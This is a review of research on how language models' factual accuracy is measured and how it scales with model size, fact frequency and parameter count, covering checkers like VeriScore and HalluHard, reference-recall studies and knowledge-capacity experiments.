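A checker that gives every claim equal weight credits a trivial claim as much as an informative one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is a human. They trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, and these models easily scored above 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. F1@K makes this worse because the ten repetitions also count as ten claims towards its target number of claims.

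Their remedy is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It removes overlap by never keeping two claims if one implies the other. It also gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{trivial facts})$$

The trivial facts are statements true of nearly any subject, such as that the person exists or breathes. A claim with a 99% probability given those facts has a weight of 0.01, while one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. The filter then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight.

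Models also pad their answers without any such training. Amatya and colleagues looked for true claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Every version of their Llama model except FAITH, which gives one-sentence answers, included at least one such claim in 36–46% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because the language model used to remove claims was right about only 55% of those it removed, measured on the claims where two human checkers agreed.

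### Claims that cannot be checked

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, including parts that are neither true nor false. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" from ordinary long answers. It also turned one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first being that the house is a place.

VeriScore, the checker by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm or refute. It also reads the neighbouring sentences so that it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts each claim. Three annotators compared the claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. The test was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money.

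Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose part of its meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without showing that the first contributed to the second. If that link is false, an answer can mislead even though every claim checked is supported. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this problem but makes evidence harder to find, because a search result has to cover all its parts.

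This problem affects explanations more than biographies. In a sample of 200 claims from each, claims averaged 7 words in biographies and 12 in answers to "explain it simply" questions. Good scores on biographies are therefore weak evidence about background text that explains causes.

### Missing evidence

Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the top Google results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so most of the claims it marks as unsupported have not been shown to be false. One undecided claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

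In their 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues measured how often this leads to a wrong verdict. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the same rates hold for all of the untrained Llama model's biographies, the share of supported claims is closer to 57% than the 35% VeriScore reported.

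The choice of source matters as much. When the researchers checked the biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the supported share fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. *FactAlign* (2024) reported that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE, but it searched Wikipedia as a whole rather than a single article. It also measured correlation (0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones), which can stay high even if every score falls by the same amount.

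Wikipedia can also be wrong. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims by Perplexity AI that the FActScore annotators had rejected. In one case, Wikipedia contradicted itself about a film producer's awards. In three others, the annotators had made a mistake, usually because the fact was not on the person's own page.

Human checkers don't always agree either. The two checkers in Amatya and colleagues' study gave the same label to 78% of claims. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), agreement among three experts was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. An automatic checker is unlikely to agree with human labels much more closely than people agree with each other.

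Newer checkers mostly aim to be more efficient. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore as extracting and checking all claims in roughly one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model. FaStFact reads longer passages from each source but skips the search when its model is already confident about a claim. Skipping the search could let a popular misconception through, since the checking model may have learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer.

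These faults affect absolute scores more than comparisons within one model family. The models whose ranking changed with the source already had similar scores. A wide gap between two model sizes, measured by one checker on the same prompts, is more likely to remain when the source changes.

### HalluHard: claims with citations

LongFact is now almost too easy to test strong models. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 family, without a search tool, gets only about 1% of its claims there wrong. Their benchmark, HalluHard, is much harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

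The checker first searches for the cited source, then checks its full text, including PDFs, for what the model attributes to it. SAFE uses only the short snippets that Google displays. In the test with the two students, the new checker matched their consensus on 87.9% of verdicts about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, a difference of about seven claims out of 120.

A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it:

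$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{claims that fail either test}}{\text{all claims checked}}$$

This definition is much stricter than the one in AA-Omniscience. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. For programming, where citations are rare, the hallucination rate is instead the share of answers that contain an invented package, import or function call.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the three fields with citations and checked up to five random claims per answer. The table shows hallucination rates, so lower is better:

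| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
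| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |

The average falls with each step up in both families. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for these models, so their relative sizes are presumed, and the models also differ in price and capability. The gains are large in law and programming, but on research papers and medical guidelines, even the best of the six models failed on more than 80% of claims when answering from memory.

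Moving to a newer generation of models helped about as much as moving to a larger model. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 58.8%, 13 points better than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was better than GPT-5 nano by the same margin. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are more useful for understanding the effect of size than for judging current systems.

Search cut the average rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

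On research questions, the researchers counted the two kinds of failure separately. Without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims cited a wrong or nonexistent source, and 83.9% said something the source did not support. With search, those figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but reduced unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. The models evidently found the right paper more easily than they reported it correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

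Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In the fields with citations, the error rate rose in later turns, and 3–20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared. In programming, the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. Tests that use single questions, such as FActScore and LongFact, would not detect either effect.

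## Recall of common and rare facts across many models

Claim-by-claim checking takes a lot of work, so most studies that use it compare only a few sizes of each model. Short answers and scholarly references are easier to mark, and researchers have collected them from dozens of models at once. This lets them relate accuracy jointly to a model's size and how often a fact appears in text. Both matter a great deal, but researchers disagree about how much added size helps with rare facts.

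### Counting a fact's appearances

The most direct way to measure how common a fact is would be to count how often the training text states it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) approximated this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. Their program processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks. A document can mention both names without stating the fact, so the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

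Even this rough count predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, a family of open models with public training text, has 176 billion parameters. It correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 matching documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with over 100,000 matching documents, the largest version got more than four times as many right as the version with 560 million parameters.

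Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because few training documents mention them or because the questions are harder. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document that matched them, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the model had rarely answered those correctly in the first run. The second run was also 30% shorter, which made the model slightly worse overall, so the deleted documents may not account for the whole drop. The experiment is still much better evidence that frequency affects recall than a correlation would be.

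BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions about rare facts, those with fewer than 100 matching documents, rose slowly and almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although their paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. Neither figure is a useful forecast, since 10¹⁸ is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

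In their view, collecting more text would not help much either, because even five times as much usually brings only small gains and large web collections largely repeat the same facts. Ranking TriviaQA questions by their number of matching documents gave nearly the same order in all five collections they compared, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

### Popular and obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure of how common a fact is, the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. They wrote PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about things like a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models on it without fine-tuning. GPT-Neo, with 20 billion parameters, got 25% right overall, and GPT-3 got 35%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the scores were much closer: 15% for a 6-billion-parameter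 GPT-Neo, 16% for the 20-billion version and 19% for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that size mainly improves memory for popular facts.

Lucky guesses may hide part of the gain from model size, because they raise the scores of small models that recall almost no facts. A person's name often hints at their nationality, and the models tended to give the most common answer to a type of question, such as "red" when asked for a colour.

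Kandpal and colleagues viewed size more favourably, calling it highly beneficial for rare facts. However, "rare" has a different meaning in each study. Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question that had no matching document, whereas PopQA's least popular subjects may include facts that appear nowhere in a model's training text, which a model of any size would be unable to recall.

Most of the gains from retrieval were on less popular subjects, where GPT-3's recall was weakest. On popular subjects, GPT-3 often did as well or better without retrieval. Adding one Wikipedia passage per question corrected a wrong answer on 17% of PopQA questions and made a right answer wrong on 10%. The passage contained the answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of those where the answer became wrong.

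Mallen and colleagues also had each model write its own background, using the method of Yu and colleagues. This helped GPT-3 considerably and the smaller models little or not at all, but even GPT-3 remained weak on obscure subjects. Generated background comes from the same memory as a direct answer, so it tends to fail on the same facts. GPT-3 did best when it wrote background for popular subjects and used retrieved passages for the rest, with a separate popularity threshold for each type of question. This combination scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best single method used on every question.

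These models are old, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on rare knowledge even as models have grown.

### Asking 38 models for references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They measured how common each topic is by the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. "Energy" and "Health" have more than 8 million works each, and "School dropout prevention in rural areas" has 32. The prompt asked for only the list, which left the models little room to indicate that they could not list ten real papers. The models produced 8,913 of a possible 9,120 references.

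Each reference received a score for quality:

$$\text{quality} = \text{authenticity} \times \text{relevance}$$

Multiplying the two means that a perfectly relevant invention scores zero, and so does a real paper on the wrong subject. Authenticity compares the details of the reference with the record of a real work:

$$\text{authenticity} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

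The weight $w_i$ is 0.25 each for the title and an identifier such as a DOI, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and the journal or publisher. The verdict $v_i$ is 1 for a match, 0.75 or 0.5 for weaker matches, 0 for a detail that the checker can't confirm, and −1 for a contradiction. Both sums exclude missing details. If a model gives the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier, authenticity is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.60.

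The language model Kimi K2 rated relevance as 1, 0.5 or 0. If it rated the same reference as partly relevant, quality would be 0.30. Its ratings matched those of two people 96.3% of the time when treated as yes-or-no answers, but agreement was modest (0.39, where 1 is perfect) when "relevant" and "partly relevant" counted as different answers. Kimi K2 was also one of the 38 models tested.

An automatic service called SourceVerify checked whether references were real by searching OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and DOI registries. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings and never accepted an invented reference. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that it failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one mistake.

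Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in its success, which the paper discloses. The other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers and excluded Smith's ratings, but a check by people outside the team would be more convincing. The checker's one kind of error is missing real papers, and if it misses more of them on obscure topics, it exaggerates the effect of frequency.

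These are the average scores for three families:

| Model | Parameters | Authenticity | Quality | Quality ÷ authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.425 | 0.322 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.724 | 0.607 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 0.779 | 0.638 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.143 | 0.113 | 0.79 |
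| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 8 billion | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 14 billion | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 32 billion | 0.362 | 0.285 | 0.79 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the average relevance of the references, with genuine ones counting most. It is about 0.8 at every size. Larger models named real papers more often, but those papers were about as relevant as the real ones smaller models named. Raters in the NVIDIA dialogue study likewise found that size improved correctness more than relevance.

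### A curve for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 of the models, those with a conventional design and a listed parameter count, from 1 to 405 billion:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

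The formula gives sensible results only when $P$ is in billions of parameters. If $P$ were the plain parameter count, even the smallest model would score above 0.99 on every topic, and if $P$ were in millions, that model would score about 0.49 on the rarest topic. Its actual average was 0.078. With $P$ in billions, the formula predicts a score of 0.69 for a 405-billion-parameter model on a topic with 38,000 works, the average on a logarithmic scale. The two models of that size scored 0.64 and 0.70.

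Here is what the formula gives for a common topic, climate change, and for the rarest one:

| Model size | 1,200,000 works | 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Whether size helps more with common or rare topics depends on whether one measures absolute or relative gains. The larger model's score is 0.55 higher than the smaller model's on climate change and 0.31 higher on the rare topic, but that is a threefold increase on climate change and a more than eightfold increase on the rare topic. Mallen and colleagues' conclusion fits the absolute gains.

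The coefficients also imply that a model has to be about 26 times as large to score as well on the topic with 32 works as a smaller model does on climate change.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic. Their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion, or at most about 35 trillion after allowing for rounding. The uncertainty in the fit matters more than this discrepancy. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error in either direction, with the others fixed, gives estimates from 18 to 66 trillion. All of these are far larger than the largest model in the fit, which has 405 billion parameters.

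The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all topics, size accounted for 79%.

### Signal and noise

Why should size and frequency combine in this way? The explanation that Smith and colleagues offer starts from superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has separate dimensions for. Each concept corresponds to a direction, written as a list of $N$ numbers, and the directions have to overlap. Recalling concept $i$ then produces

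$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i \rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$$

where the brackets measure how far two directions coincide. The first term is the signal from the concept itself, and the sum is interference from all the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.01 with 10,000. More parameters provide more dimensions and so reduce the noise, while frequent repetition in the training text strengthens the signal. Recall works when the signal is stronger than the noise.

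If the signal grows as a power of frequency and $N$ as a power of model size, the logarithm of signal over noise is a weighted sum of the logarithms of frequency and model size. This matches the expression inside the sigmoid, apart from the constant. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test each power law separately, and that they chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and keeps scores between 0 and 1. A linear function of the same two logarithms explains 57% of the variation, almost as much as the sigmoid's 60%. So the scores are good evidence that size and frequency both matter, but weak evidence for this mechanism.

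The sigmoid has three regions, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. In the floor region, models fill in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references from the 1-billion-parameter Llama were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

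Models whose recall is still improving with size often name a real paper but get some of the details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Larger models also recalled less famous work, with the median citation count of correctly recalled papers falling from 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 806 for the largest. Among models whose scores are levelling off, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so scores may level off higher than the closed models suggest.

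### Size or training?

Smith and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary size while keeping training the same. The larger models may also have learned from more or better text, in which case the formula's estimate of the effect of size would include some of the benefit of training.

The scores show clear signs that training matters. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61, while the newer Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 0.45. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored six times as high as the Qwen3 model of that size and came close to Mistral Large 2, which is 15 times its size and scored 0.36.

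The measure of frequency has a similar problem. The researchers couldn't examine the training text, so they counted works in a catalogue instead, and that count reflects how many papers a model can choose from as well as how often a topic is repeated. For "Health", a model can pick ten famous papers out of 8.5 million, but ten references on the rarest topic are nearly a third of everything listed there. A model may therefore know common and rare papers equally well and still do worse on the narrow topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes the two effects. Only training runs that vary model size and frequency separately could settle how much each contributes, and the retraining by Kandpal and colleagues varied only frequency, at one model size.

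### Stored but hard to recall

A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may still have learned it. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but recall often differed by more than 25 points.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the stricter rules for counting a fact as known. The same rules apply to popular facts, so they are probably not the whole reason models do so much worse on rare ones. Models also did worse on questions that reverse the order in which the source text introduces two things, but in a multiple-choice test they recognized the answers equally well in either order.

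Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. Larger models were not necessarily better at recalling what they had stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore expect that improving recall will help the strongest models more than increasing their size.

Reasoning doesn't always help. In the test by Smith and colleagues, it raised the quality of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's references from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.17 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.29 to 0.21 at 32 billion. A request for references may give a model less to reason from than a question about a king of Nepal.

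### Total and active parameters

For many current models, "size" can mean either total or active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Its total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are those it uses at any one step. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so it takes much less compute to run than a conventional, or dense, model of the same total size.

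The total number of parameters seems to matter most for remembering facts. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. In the test by Smith and colleagues, Scout scored 0.21 and Maverick scored 0.60. Across 28 dense and mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 71% of the variation in average quality.

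Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, provide firmer evidence because they trained the models themselves. They trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same 65 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages, Wikipedia and similar text. On TriviaQA, Natural Questions and other tests of world knowledge, a mixture-of-experts model did about as well as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although it used far fewer of them at each step. They found the same pattern when they had models memorize an artificial phone book.

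This is possible because a model can divide what it memorizes among its experts. If it spreads $n$ unrelated items evenly over $K$ experts, each expert has to store only about $n/K$ of them, and only the expert that stores a given item has to be active.

On tests of common-sense and mathematical reasoning, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a single-layer model whose experts are too narrow cannot solve some problems about connections in a graph, however many experts it has. A model generating background for a question can therefore recall many facts with little compute, yet be less able to work out how those facts bear on the question.

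Even for recall, total parameters may improve scores slightly less in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarest topic, while the curve fitted to dense models gives 0.91 and 0.56 for a dense model with as many total parameters.

### Estimating the size of closed models

If factual accuracy rises steadily with size, one can estimate a model's size from its answers. This would be useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret. Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tried it in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026). The title refers to the idea that better training can't make unrelated facts fit into ever fewer parameters.

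The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Six models of increasing strength define the tiers: a question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not. The last tier contains questions that none of the six got right. In the original scoring, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores by tier and fitted a line to 89 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

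$$A = 0.147 \log_{10} N + 0.132, \qquad \hat{N} = 10^{(A - 0.132)/0.147}$$

$A$ is the average score, $N$ is the size in billions of parameters, and $\hat{N}$ is the estimate for a model of unknown size. The fit explained 92% of the variation. When Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.6, and the 90% range extended by a factor of 3 in each direction.

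When the line is used in reverse, to estimate a model's size from its score, small errors in the score become large errors in the estimated size. A score of 0.72 corresponds to 10 trillion parameters, and a score of 0.77 to 22 trillion. Li used this method to estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper stated the opposite. This change raised the scores of small models most, because they guess more often, and so flattened the line and increased the estimates for strong models. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, some because several researchers shared a name. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters,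 with a 90% range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

Sturb and LawrenceC have little confidence in the lower figure either. Their corrections didn't always improve the estimates for models whose true size is known. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, got closer, going from 3.1 trillion to 0.68 trillion. The estimate for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, got slightly worse, going from 589 billion to 564 billion.

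In reply, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li tried different penalties for wrong answers, with and without the adjustment to negative scores, and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li has since dropped the penalty and now gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

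The results for open models are more reliable because their sizes are known. Li found that total parameters explained 79% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models and active parameters 51%. This agrees with the other evidence, but the difference is smaller than it looks because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The typical error in estimating a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

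Li also tested whether newer models remember more than older ones of the same size. Across 96 open models, the average score changed by −0.001 per month after adjusting for size, which is indistinguishable from no change. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis, also adjusting for developer and model family, and the monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero. An increase of 0.004 per month would, over a year, raise the score about as much as doubling a model's size, so the result doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Between 2023 and April 2026, models of a given size improved greatly on tests such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and HumanEval, a coding test, but little of that gain extended to the recall of rare facts.

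## Theory and controlled training experiments

To separate the effect of size from that of training text, researchers have trained models of several sizes on facts they chose themselves, so they know which facts each model was trained on and how often each one appeared. These experiments explain why larger models should recall more facts. Other researchers have proved limits that hold for a model of any size, and these limits show which errors added size can't remove.

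### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. They drew each person's details at random, so a model cannot infer a birthday from a name and has to memorize it.

They measured the memorized information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and picking one of $D$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 D$ bits:

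| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

A model can also know a detail partly, so the count depends on the probability it gives to the truth:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P}$$

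$R$ is the number of bits per parameter, $P$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of people. $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average of $-\ln(\text{probability})$ for the true names and the true details. If the model gives every true detail a probability of 1, $p_2$ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. If it splits the probability evenly between a person's true employer and one other, that person counts for one bit less.

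Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, counting all wordings of the fact. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Network design had little effect on capacity at 1,000 appearances.

These figures make it possible to estimate the size a model needs. Suppose it has to learn 10 million of the invented people. Each name takes $\log_2(160/10) = 4$ bits, so each person takes 51.6 bits and all of them together take 516 million:

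| Training text | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times | 2 | 258 million |
| Each fact 100 times | 1 | 516 million |
| Each fact 100 times, plus seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 10 billion |

The last row is only a rough extrapolation because it applies a twentyfold loss that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on smaller models. Junk data did less harm to facts that appeared 1,000 times, but it still cut capacity from about 2 bits per parameter to roughly 0.8. When the researchers put a marker before the useful text, much like a web address that identifies a Wikipedia page, the loss for rarer facts fell from twentyfold to twofold.

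Capacity therefore grows in proportion to model size, but a rare fact takes up more parameters than a common one. This fits the curve for finished models, where the score rises with both model size and the frequency of the fact.

Two models with the same parameter count can also hold different amounts of knowledge if their parameters are stored at different precision. Developers often round a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the knowledge a model could store, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

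Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The comparison is weakly supported. They estimate that the two sources total 20.5 billion words, but offer only their belief that these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or under 0.7 bits per word. The storage estimate also requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times during training.

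### Later estimates

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured capacity on uniformly random data, which has no patterns for a model to learn instead of memorizing. Storing random strings is a different task from storing facts in English sentences, so their result doesn't show that the estimate of 2 bits per parameter was wrong.

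*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) questions whether one ratio is enough. It fits the smallest network width needed to memorize $N$ items perfectly, and finds that this width grows only logarithmically with $N$ over the range tested. Growth that slow can't continue indefinitely if every item adds new information, because a finite set of parameters holds a finite number of bits.

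Reasoning over facts appears to take far more parameters than storing them. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) trained models to reason over networks of connected facts, and found that the best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of information in the data. That is 0.008 bits per parameter, about 250 times less than the storage figure. The ratio is rough because the two studies define the information in their data differently. Still, a small model might be able to store the facts needed to answer a question but be unable to connect them.

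### The same test with real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity again rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

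Training length had a different effect. Capacity rose quickly at first and levelled off after about 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the data:

$$C = C^* - \alpha e^{-\beta \cdot \text{epochs}}$$

$C^*$ is the most that a model of that size can hold, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models memorized almost nothing at the required accuracy. Pretraining usually makes one pass through its text, so a model is unlikely to memorize a fact that the text states only a few times.

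Lu and colleagues repeated the test on Wikidata and estimated that storing all of its 15 billion facts would take a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, and 100 epochs of training. This estimate extrapolates a linear trend to a model about 2,000 times the size of their largest, which had half a billion parameters.

They also found that models use extra capacity to store facts that follow from other facts. Learning which company a person represents took as much capacity as learning an unrelated fact, even when the model was also learning who represents that company. The difference between two companies' longitudes also took extra capacity, although it can be calculated from the two longitudes. Only closely matching details about the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared capacity. Real text contains many such related facts, so a count of distinct bits probably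 understates the size a model needs. Facts learned later also overwrote earlier ones, which particularly hurts rare facts because later text seldom repeats them.

### Fabrication about facts the model has seen

A model can fabricate because it never saw a fact or because it failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, separated these causes by training only on a database of three-part facts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. Each fact appeared once per epoch. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, gave them the first two parts of a fact and counted the answer as fabricated if it matched none of the completions in the training data. The models could not abstain.

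Larger models and longer training both reduced fabrication about facts in the training data. On the smallest dataset, with about 6.5 million facts, the fabrication rate fell to around 5% for the largest model after the longest training. That model had about 250 parameters per fact, which should be ample according to the storage estimates above.

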